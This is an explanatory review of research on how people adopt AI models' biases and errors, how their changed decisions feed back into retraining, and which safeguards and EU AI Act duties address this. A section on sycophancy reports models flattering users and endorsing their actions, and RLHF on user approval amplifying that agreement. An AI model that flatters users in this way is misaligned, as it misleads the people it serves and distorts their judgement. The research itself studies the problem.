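A person who can't judge a piece of advice can still decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI is available. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Unlike the farming decisions, these questions have right answers. The researchers chose them because the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

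In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for answering "I don't know". The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: on request, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
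| 2: on request, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4: shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it only 9.2%. The AI must therefore have led some people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. In the second experiment, which measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence rose from 30 without AI to 76 with it.

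Having money at stake made people more careful. They asked for advice less often and gave more correct answers when they had access to it, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. At the rates in the second experiment, people with AI would lose an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without it.

The results probably exaggerate what happens with a good model. Marcoccia and colleagues report that several stronger models answered most of these questions correctly much of the time, and someone with a reliable adviser has less reason to say "I don't know". Nobody has yet tested whether people decline to answer as rarely when the advice is usually right. The experiments do show that people can stop declining when they should, because the AI's wrong answers looked no less certain to them than its correct ones.

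### Deference or persuasion

People may agree with a machine because its reasons convince them (persuasion) or because they leave the decision to it (deference). Their final answers can be the same in both cases.

The Greek teachers' response to the label looks like deference. The exercise, the proposed mark and the error were identical, so the AI label gave them no new argument for a low mark. Deference also seems to better explain why some of Wilson's participants moved towards recommendations they called poor. The film experiments are less clear. People's higher confidence suggests they believed the AI, but some stopped asking for its advice once mistakes cost 10 cents, so a lack of effort probably contributed.

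In the farming study, the agent gave reasons for its advice, and there is some evidence that they persuaded participants. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent opposed that side than if it agreed. They also repeated the agent's arguments afterwards. But people who simply went along with the agent and then had to justify their choice might well repeat its arguments too, because those were the ones at hand. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the reasons themselves changed participants' minds.

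The agent could argue well for either option, and if the coin had landed the other way, most of these analysts would probably have defended the opposite choice. An organisation that relies on the analyst as an independent check on the agent therefore doesn't get one, even when the agent persuades the analyst with an honest argument, as a colleague might.

Whether the analyst was convinced or only deferred to the agent matters more for what they do next. An analyst who became convinced that yield per hectare is the right measure may teach it to colleagues who have never used the agent, but one who only deferred has no such reason to. Researchers could help tell the two apart by giving participants a second dataset to analyse without the agent.

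## Whether changed decisions feed back into the next model

An analyst who has adopted an agent's preferred method can pass it on to colleagues. The next agent will learn it only if a developer trains that agent on the analyst's work. If nobody retrains the model, people may still inherit its bias, but the bias can't grow from one version to the next.

Human decisions get into training data in three main ways. The first is through records of past decisions, as when a county trains a model to predict which children its agency will remove from home and uses its staff's decisions as the right answers. The second is labelling, in which a model suggests labels, people check them, and the checked labels become training data. The third is approval, as when chatbot companies train later versions to produce answers that users rate highly.

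### How fast a bias could grow

A simple model shows what determines whether a bias grows. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real workplace. Suppose people's decisions have a certain bias, and a model trained on them has a bias *g* times as large. People who work with the model adopt a share *a* of the gap between its bias and their own. Meanwhile, outside correction, such as audits or news of how past cases turned out, removes a share *c* of the bias they started with. After each round of training and use:

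new bias = old bias × (1 + *a*(*g* − 1) − *c*)

If people start with a bias of 3 points, and *g* = 2, *a* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.1, the model's bias is 6 points, 3 more than theirs. People adopt 0.6 points of that gap and outside correction removes 0.3, which leaves them with a bias of 3.3 points. After ten rounds, their bias is about 7.8 points. If *c* is 0.3 instead, it falls to 2.7 points after one round and about 1.05 after ten. The bias grows whenever *a*(*g* − 1) is larger than *c*, so a fairly small change in any of the three numbers can reverse its direction.

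The values from Glickman and Sharot's faces experiment imply much stronger feedback. Their network increased a 3-point bias to 15 points, so *g* was 5, and the next group of people ended up with about three-quarters of the network's bias. With no outside correction, the bias would roughly quadruple each round, from 3 points to 12 and then to 49, almost the maximum of 50, which would mean calling every array sad.

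Few workplaces are likely to come close to this, because the amplification depended on very noisy answers. The formula also holds *a* constant, but people would probably stop following a model that had become visibly lopsided.

### A limit on the growth

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) proves that under certain conditions a bias can't keep growing indefinitely, though it can in the simple model. In the paper's example, some users accept a model's tags for their photos and others write their own. The developer later collects all the tagged photos and retrains the model on them.

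Let *m* be the number of new examples that people label in each round and *k* the number that the model labels. Let *δ* be the most by which a newly trained model's bias can differ from the bias in its training data. However many rounds follow, the model's bias differs from that of the original human labels by at most:

(*m* + *k*) / *m* × *δ*

With 20 new human labels for every 80 from the model, and a *δ* of 0.02, the limit is 100/20 × 0.02 = 0.10. The growth stops there because the human labels keep diluting the model's. When the model is 0.10 away from the original labels, the new data is 0.08 away, because the model supplies 80% of the labels. Retraining can add another 0.02, which brings the model back to 0.10.

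The main condition, which Taori and Hashimoto call uniform faithfulness, is that the model reproduces the bias in its training data to within *δ*, whatever the labels are. They also assume that *δ* doesn't increase as the dataset grows. Many models don't meet the main condition when cases are ambiguous. Suppose 67% of the women in a set of hospital photos are nurses and the rest are doctors, but nothing in the photos shows which is which. A model that always picks the likelier label will tag every new photo "nurse". If it tags as many photos as the dataset already contains, the share of nurses rises to 83%. Glickman and Sharot's network amplified people's bias for the same reason. In the photo example, *δ* is 33 percentage points, so the limit of five times *δ* is more than 100% and therefore useless.

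A model that assigned the two labels at random in the original proportions would keep the share at 67%. But it would be right about only 56% of the photos, compared with 67% for the model that always predicts "nurse", so a developer who cares about accuracy has a reason to choose the model that amplifies bias.

Taori and Hashimoto also tested the theory by repeatedly retraining real models. In a standard image-classification task, bias stayed within the predicted limit. In a task of describing who is doing what in a picture, *δ* was large from the start and gender bias rose quickly. The output of text generators became more toxic and repetitive, but much less so when they chose words at random from the likely options than when they searched for the most probable text.

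The proof assumes that the new human labels are as good as the original ones. People who inherit a model's bias break this assumption, and the more of the bias they adopt, the less their labels restrain the loop. If the people who write their own tags have adopted a share *a* of the model's extra bias, the same arithmetic gives a limit of 0.10 / (1 − *a*). The limit is 0.125 if they adopt a fifth of the extra bias and 0.20 if they adopt half, and there is no limit if they adopt all of it.

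### Loops that don't change anyone's judgement

A model's bias can also grow without anyone adopting it. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five feedback loops by what a decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses or applies to the system next time | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
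| Individual | A person's actual characteristics | Recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | A person's recorded characteristics | A borrower who gets a loan and repays it gains a better credit score |
| Machine-learning model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer learns about the skills of only the people it hired |
| Outcome | The result that the model is trying to predict | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

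Predictive policing, in which a model assigns patrols using crime records, is an example of the fourth loop. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have ten crimes a week that a patrol would record, but the first starts with 11 crimes on file and the second with 10. Each week the model sends the only patrol to the neighbourhood with more recorded crime. After ten weeks the files show 111 crimes in the first and still 10 in the second. The officers may have recorded everything they saw accurately and may think no worse of the first neighbourhood than before. The error comes from where the model sent them, so correcting their beliefs would not help.

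If a person makes the final decision, all five loops pass through that person's decisions, but each would work the same way if the person learned nothing from the model. Inherited bias also requires the model's advice to change how the decision-maker judges later cases. The individual loop comes closest, since the reader's opinions do change, but the reader receives the recommendations and the recommender system makes the decisions. Pagan and colleagues checked their classification against 24 papers on feedback loops and fairness, and it covered all the examples they found, so researchers in that field had apparently paid little attention to decision-makers whose judgement changes.

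The two kinds of loop can also work together. A recruiter who has adopted a model's preference for men will contact fewer women, so the next model will have fewer women's replies to learn from. An increase in a model's bias after retraining therefore doesn't alone show that people learned its bias, because a loop like the one in policing could have the same result.

### Labels that people check

People who check a model's labels see its suggestion every time, so they could easily let its errors through. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied such checking with 2,784 online participants. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, with errors like those language models had made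 on the same kind of task. The results cover the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong, which contradicts the studies in which early errors changed how much people relied on a model.

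The kind of error left in a dataset matters more for the next model than the number of errors. Participants caught 82% of mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions count. If a model makes 100 digit mistakes and 100 rule mistakes, and reviewers correct every error they catch, 18 digit mistakes and 69 rule mistakes remain, so the share of rule mistakes rises from 50% to 79%. A new model can learn a consistent misreading of the rules, whereas swapped digits follow no pattern it could learn. Checking can therefore make a dataset much more accurate and still leave mostly errors that the next model will repeat.

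Deference to the AI probably doesn't explain most of the missed rule errors. In one table the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the rules well, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Participants seem to have misjudged the difficult tables, accepting wrong figures and rejecting correct ones. Because everyone saw suggestions, the experiment can't show whether people would have produced better labels without them. Beck and colleagues also didn't train a model on the results.

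They cite earlier work in which errors were more systematic when people checked a machine's labels and more random when people labelled from scratch. They also warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate the labels' quality if all the reviewers saw the same suggestion.

In a survey a week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign these attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. If people who like AI are more likely to take on this kind of checking, more of the model's errors will go uncorrected.

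### Reviewers who are also the source of truth

Beck and colleagues could tell which labels were wrong because experts had already established the right figures. Many organisations have no independent record of the right answers. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, give an example of learning to defer without one, in which a company wants to automate most of its hiring. Its employees assess the first applicants, a model learns from their assessments, and the company then asks the same employees about applicants when the model is unsure.

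Suppose 70% of the reviewers are biased against one group and the other 30% against a second group. Each reviewer is always right about the group they favour and right half the time about the other, and the system picks one reviewer at random for each case. Accuracy is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85% for the group that most reviewers favour, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% for the other group. Keswani and colleagues prove that further training of the usual kind doesn't reduce this 20-point gap, because the system counts its own final answers as correct and gives more weight to reviewers who agree with them. Since most reviewers share a bias, the system treats their shared errors as correct answers.

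The proof shows that the gap persists, not that it grows. It assumes that the reviewers' biases are fixed and that one reviewer decides each case. If the biased reviewers are only guessing about the group they disfavour, their errors will fall on different people, and the majority of a large panel will nearly always be right. But reviewers who have all learned from the same model will tend to be wrong about the same people, and a majority vote can't correct that. On a panel, errors inherited from a model would therefore do more damage than the same number of unrelated human errors.

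### People who know they are training an AI

People may also change their decisions because they know a model will learn from them, even if it hasn't given them advice. Treiman, Ho and Kool tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

In the first experiment in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and did not tell the other 103 this. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the other group, and about as many fair ones. The result was the same in a second experiment, when only other people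 would face the AI.

Rejecting an unfair offer cost participants very little. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 meant a 1 in 24 chance of losing 15 cents. People might be less willing to train an AI to be fair if it cost them more.

The change also outlasted the training. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments in which participants later played again, knowing that no AI would learn from their choices. Those who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers more often than those who had not. The researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit.

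Their later paper, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), makes a deliberate strategy a less likely explanation. In that study, the AI learned how to respond to proposals, so participants could have earned more, both immediately and later, by accepting low offers and teaching the AI to do the same, but they still rejected low offers. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences. The researchers hadn't asked them about their motives.

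These results complicate the use of logged decisions as training data. Recruiters who know that their choices will train next year's model may choose differently, and the model will learn from those changed choices. This doesn't necessarily make the model worse, since people's choices in these experiments became fairer. But people can have other aims. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

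### Users who approve of agreement

With chatbots, the person who receives the advice often also rates it. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than it should. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When people described a conflict in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

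In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues compared a model that endorsed the user's behaviour with one that criticised it. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to the agreeable model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the agreeable model again. The experiments included no neutral model, so some of these differences may reflect a dislike of criticism more than a liking for flattery.

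If developers train models on such ratings, they will reward agreement. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a score, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that when the training pressure is weak, sycophancy rises if answers that agree with a user's false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it.

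Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 40% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. In the standard model of such comparisons, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.55/0.45)^*β*, where *β* measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. The chatbot then agrees 45% of the time if *β* is 1, 65% if it is 5, and 83% if it is 10. Training thus turns a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. The effect is much weaker if the chatbot almost never agreed before training, because there are few agreeing answers to reinforce. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, scores that favoured agreement were common, and the models' behaviour shifted in every set-up they tried.

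In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. This is good evidence that users' approval can change a widely used model, although OpenAI hasn't published a test that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

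Sycophancy is weaker evidence of a loop. People liked agreement before chatbots existed, so training on their ratings could make models more sycophantic up to some level and then stop, without any change in what people prefer. For sycophancy to keep growing, people who get used to agreeable models would have to rate agreement more and more highly. Cheng and colleagues argue that engagement and training could reinforce each other in this way, but they measured only what people thought after a single interaction and did not train a new model on the ratings.

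### What it would take to follow the whole loop

None of the studies discussed so far followed the whole loop in a real workplace, though such a study may exist elsewhere. The Jobindex data and Kwong's case study of a nurse practitioner concern the half from model to person, and the GPT-4o update concerns the half from person to model. Glickman and Sharot's chain covered both halves, but only in a laboratory and for a single pass. In November 2026, Hopkins, Modi and colleagues were still calling for independent long-term studies of how sustained chatbot use affects people's judgement, in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*.

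One obstacle is that privacy concerns make it "almost impossible" to get real hiring data, according to Aylin Caliskan, senior author of the American experiment on racially biased recommendations, in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

A study of the whole loop would also need a comparison group that never sees the model, so researchers would have to assign whole offices, not single cases, to work with or without it. At regular intervals, everyone would judge the same set of test cases without advice. The researchers would then train two new models of the same design, one on each group's decisions. Both groups would have to decide similar cases, or the new models could differ because of a loop like the one in policing. To tell whether any difference was an error, the researchers would need the right answers for the test cases, including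 for the kinds of people the organisation usually rejects.

The study would have to continue through several rounds of retraining. In the illustration with *c* = 0.1, the bias of people who use the model rises from 3 points to 3.3 after one round, while the bias of people who never see it falls to 2.7 through outside correction alone. If the decisions are yes-or-no and split about evenly, researchers would need roughly 56,000 independent decisions from each group to make this 0.6-point difference twice its standard error. After ten rounds the difference would be 6.7 points, and about 440 decisions from each group would be enough. Ten rounds would take ten years in an organisation that retrains its model once a year.

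## Which safeguards reduce inherited bias, and what the law requires

Employers, courts and hospitals have to choose safeguards without waiting ten years for such a study. Each view of the feedback loop suggests a different remedy. If people learn the machine's bias, they need a less biased machine. If bias comes from people using the machine's advice selectively, organisations could limit their discretion, for instance by requiring a supervisor's approval for overrides. If people can correct the machine, they need enough time, information and authority to do it.

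A less biased model should reduce bias both while people use it and afterwards, because they have less bias to follow and less to learn. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, used models they had trained to be similarly accurate on light and dark skin. Among members of the public, the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin was 3.3 percentage points when they worked alone and 1.7 points with the model's help. Among primary care doctors, it fell from 4.6 points to 2.9. Chance could explain these small changes. A model's accuracy also matters. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which a model that was right only 47% of the time widened the gap among doctors.

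The evidence on limiting discretion is mixed. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the hotline staff in Allegheny County caught wrong scores and kept a racial gap from growing. Limits can also make human review meaningless. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data-protection regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Advisers in Polish employment offices could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

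The remaining safeguards are meant to improve the conditions in which people make judgments. Some may prevent errors in the current case without stopping people from gradually adopting the model's bias, so the two effects need separate tests.

### Warnings about the machine's errors

Telling people that the machine makes mistakes takes almost no effort. Vicente and Matute ran three experiments to test whether this warning protects people's later judgement. They used their tissue-sample task, in which people classify 60 samples with a biased AI and then 25 alone.

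In the first experiment, one group of students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The true error rate was 16.7%. In the second experiment, some of the online participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment repeated this and added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI. The table shows error rates on the kind of sample the AI always got wrong.

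| Experiment | What participants read | First 60 samples | Last 25 samples, all without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

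The only clear difference between groups was that people who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people who read nothing, in the second half of the assisted phase. "20% wrong" also seems to have worked better than "80% correct", but that difference could be chance. The experiment therefore gives some support to mentioning errors, but little to one wording over the other. Not knowing the error rate doesn't seem to have been the problem, because the group that read nothing estimated it at 22%, closer to the truth than either of the other groups, and still followed the most bad advice.

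The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment. In the third, it hardly affected how often people followed bad advice, and warned participants using the AI made far more errors than people working without it. After the AI was removed, the unwarned group still did detectably worse than people who had never used it, but the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced inherited bias, although the difference between the warned and unwarned groups (15% against 24%) was not statistically significant.

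The three experiments are more convincing together. A rough calculation combining them, using the "20% wrong" group from the first, suggests that warnings cut later errors by about 12 percentage points, give or take 5. The warnings did not clearly help with evenly split samples, on which the AI had never given advice. In the first two experiments, warned and unwarned participants classified these samples in line with the AI's bias about equally often.

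The warnings did no visible harm, but people could do this task almost perfectly without the AI, so they lost nothing by ignoring it. On a harder task, a warning might also make them reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. They also cite one by Vered and colleagues in which people followed incorrect advice despite a warning.

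### Judging before seeing the advice

People who see a model's answer first may never form a view of their own. Xu and colleagues tested this with 623 members of the public, who decided whether moles were cancerous, and 153 primary care doctors, who named skin conditions from photos. Each participant judged 12 images twice. Half answered on their own and then again after seeing the model's suggestion, while the others saw the suggestion before their first answer and then reconsidered with it hidden.

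By the second judgement, accuracy was about the same in both orders, but people who saw the suggestion first were more deferential. The researchers counted people as deferential if they were never right about an image that the model got wrong. Seeing the suggestion first raised the share of deferential people by about 8 percentage points among the public, which could be chance, and by 19 points among doctors who also received an explanation written by a language model.

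This measure works badly for the doctors. Their first answer was right in only 11.5% of cases without AI, and each saw only two or three images that the model got wrong. If these images were as difficult as the rest, a doctor who ignored the model would miss two of them 78% of the time (0.885²) and would then count as deferential. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, concludes that doctors' ability to catch errors "depends on thinking for themselves first". The experiment is weak evidence for this conclusion, which may still be true.

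There is better evidence that judging first doesn't prevent inherited bias. Glickman and Sharot's participants judged every array of faces before seeing the network's answer, and their own answers still moved most of the way to its bias. Judging first can also make people cling to their own answer and reject good advice. Its main benefit for the feedback loop may be that it gives an organisation a record of people's own judgements that could reveal a gradual shift. The EDPS suggests collecting such answers, when time allows, to detect automation bias.

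### Keeping the two judgements separate

Independent aggregation goes further and never shows people the model's answer. In the version that Berger and colleagues tested, the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and a model judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without advice. If *h* and *m* are again the shares of cases that a person and the model get right alone, and all three make their errors independently:

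accuracy = *h* × *m* + *h* × (1 − *m*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *m* × *h*

If people are right 70% of the time and the model 80%, the final decision is right with probability 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826. The first term covers cases that the first person and the model both get right. In the other two, only one of them is right and the second person sides with the correct answer. In the earlier example, a person with the same abilities who took advice from the same model was right 78.8% of the time. However, the first person and the model disagree in 38% of cases, and each of these takes up a second person's time.

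On the ten real datasets, the method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people given advice. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Berger and colleagues calculated these results from answers that people had already given, so the study did not test the method in a hospital or office. The method also used a second opinion that the advised people did not have, which may account for some of its advantage.

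The tree was more accurate overall than advised people because the models were right 77% of the time. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the model was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the model was wrong. People and models tend to find the same cases difficult, so the second person rejected the model's wrong answers only 47% of the time, while advised people who had started with the right answer kept it 80% of the time. If a model's errors fall mainly on one group, combining independent judgments could therefore improve overall accuracy but leave that group worse off than advice would.

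Hiding the model's answers should protect strongly against inherited bias, because people can't learn from answers they never see, but Berger and colleagues did not follow anyone over time. Hiding the answers also can't remove a bias that people and the model already share. If the model learned its bias from past decisions by the same staff, both will tend to give the same wrong answer, and because they agree, no second person will look at the case.

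### Advice designed for the cases where people need it

A less drastic option is to give advice only when it is likely to help. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this in a hiring game with 1,083 online participants. Each participant made 25 decisions about fictional applicants, knowing the job each applicant wanted but not their personality type. The algorithm's advice was based only on personality type. All the engineering applicants were good hires, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants.

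The ordinary algorithm recommended whichever decision was more often right for a personality type. For one type, it recommended hiring mainly because of the engineers. But participants already knew that engineers were good, so McLaughlin and Spiess designed another algorithm around only the sales and communications applicants. They also tested versions of both algorithms that gave no advice on two of the five personality types.

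| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Ordinary | 76.2% |
| Ordinary, sometimes withheld | 78.8% |
| Designed for sales and communications | 81.6% |
| Designed for sales and communications, sometimes withheld | 80.1% |

People did better when some of the ordinary algorithm's advice was withheld, but they did best with an algorithm that always gave advice and concentrated on what they didn't know. Its lead over the version that sometimes withheld advice could be due to chance. The ordinary algorithm would have scored 76% on its own, so its users did no better than if they had always followed it.

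The better design recommends rejecting some good engineers, on the assumption that people will override it and hire them anyway. If recruiters became less careful after months of use, they might follow this advice, and the design would become harmful. Withholding advice also has a risk. McLaughlin and Spiess cite *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* for the finding that people rely more on advice when they receive it only some of the time. A real employer would also have to find out what its recruiters know, which the researchers knew exactly because they had invented the applicants.

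### Explanations and training

Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing, even though they should help people notice errors. When Xu and colleagues' model was right about a mole, its advice raised the public's accuracy by 13.4 points with an explanation from a language model and 8.6 points without one. When the model was wrong, its advice lowered accuracy by 21.1 points with an explanation and 14.6 points without one. The model was right on ten of every 12 images, so people gained more overall from the explained advice.

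On the same figures, explanations could widen a disparity. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients in one group and 50% in another. With predictions alone, accuracy would rise by about 6 points in the first group (0.9 × 8.6 − 0.1 × 14.6) and fall by 3 in the second, a difference of 9 points. With explanations, it would rise by 10 points and fall by 4, a difference of 14. These estimates assume that people respond the same way for both groups, which the experiment did not test.

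Wrong advice hardly changed doctors' accuracy, but this may not mean they were much more resistant to it, because they were so rarely right without AI that their accuracy had little room to fall. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the study by Zewe, reports that doctors did best with a prediction and no explanation. Those doctors scored about 8 points higher than doctors who received the language model's explanations, but the difference could be due to chance. In another experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored higher when an AI explained its predictions (82.7%) than when it gave predictions alone (79.9%), although 20 of them got worse. None of these results shows whether explanations affect what people do after the AI is gone.

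Training might help people use both advice and explanations better. The EDPS recommends showing staff examples of a system's failures and cites research in which direct experience of failures reduced automation bias. In McLaughlin and Spiess's game, better-designed advice had clear benefits for the 585 people who had correctly answered questions about how their algorithm worked, but not for the other 376 who received advice. This result makes a short course in AI literacy worth trying but doesn't show that one would work, because the people who understood the algorithm may simply have been more careful. Other brief measures, such as the association test in Wilson's hiring experiment and the money at stake in Marcoccia's film questions, have had limited or uncertain effects.

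### More time for each decision

Any safeguard that asks people to think takes time, and many workplaces introduced AI to save time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied time pressure with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

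The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But some errors were new. One common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that line could mislead a doctor about treatment. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates (7%), experts moved from the right side of the line to the wrong side, in agreement with a wrong AI estimate. In 29, they moved from the wrong side to the right side, in agreement with a correct one. Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway, since people's estimates vary from one fortnight to the next.

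These harmful changes were equally common with and without the time limit, occurring in 19 of 280 assisted estimates in each case. The resulting estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (28 points, compared with 19 without it), but with so few cases this could be chance. The evidence is firmer that experts relied on the AI more when they were rushed. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it).

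Giving people more time would therefore probably reduce reliance a little, but that is not always an improvement. When hurrying makes people less accurate, it can be sensible to rely more on a model that is usually better. The experiment also lasted only two short sessions, so it can't show whether people who are always rushed pick up more of a model's bias.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, courts and medicine. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their strengths and limits, interpret their output correctly and override it. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which the Act calls automation bias.

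Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn while in use to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence a system's future input.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The EU amended the Act during 2026 to delay the oversight duties but did not change the duties themselves. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that they will apply to the main group of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For other high-risk systems, such as those built into regulated products, the deadline is August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect.

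Data-protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The EDPS argues that a decision is still in effect automated if an employee approves the output mainly because it came from a machine. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it advises organisations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone. It gives the example of Spanish police, who followed the recommendations of a tool for assessing domestic violence in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show that officers had stopped thinking, because officers using their own judgement would also often agree with a good tool.

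The EDPS paper is guidance and does not claim to interpret the law. Besides training, it recommends giving staff enough time, protecting them from reprisals when they override a system, and auditing how closely they follow its advice. It also suggests a second reviewer, who can either check the first person's decision or judge the case independently. Organisations can also plant test cases to keep people alert. At airports, for example, software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of luggage and then shows screeners whether they caught them.

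### How the duties compare with the evidence

Article 14 relies heavily on awareness, which may not be enough. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, a warning hardly changed how often people followed the AI's bad advice. Vicente and Matute also point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need. A developer could therefore give overseers all the required information without showing that those overseers catch errors.

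Article 15 concerns systems that keep learning, but people can also inherit bias from a model that never changes. A recruiter who has adopted such a model's preferences may apply them to cases where no AI is involved, which the article does not cover. If the employer later trains a new model on those decisions, the Act's rules on training data may apply, but a developer who checks the data for bias might not know that an earlier model helped cause it.

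### Whether the law should require tests of oversight

One way to close these gaps would be to require evidence that oversight works. While the Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine called for compulsory randomised trials as part of the pre-sale assessment of high-risk systems. If a trial found biases that human oversight couldn't prevent, the system couldn't be used in its current form. The article also called for the Act to acknowledge that effective oversight may sometimes be impossible.

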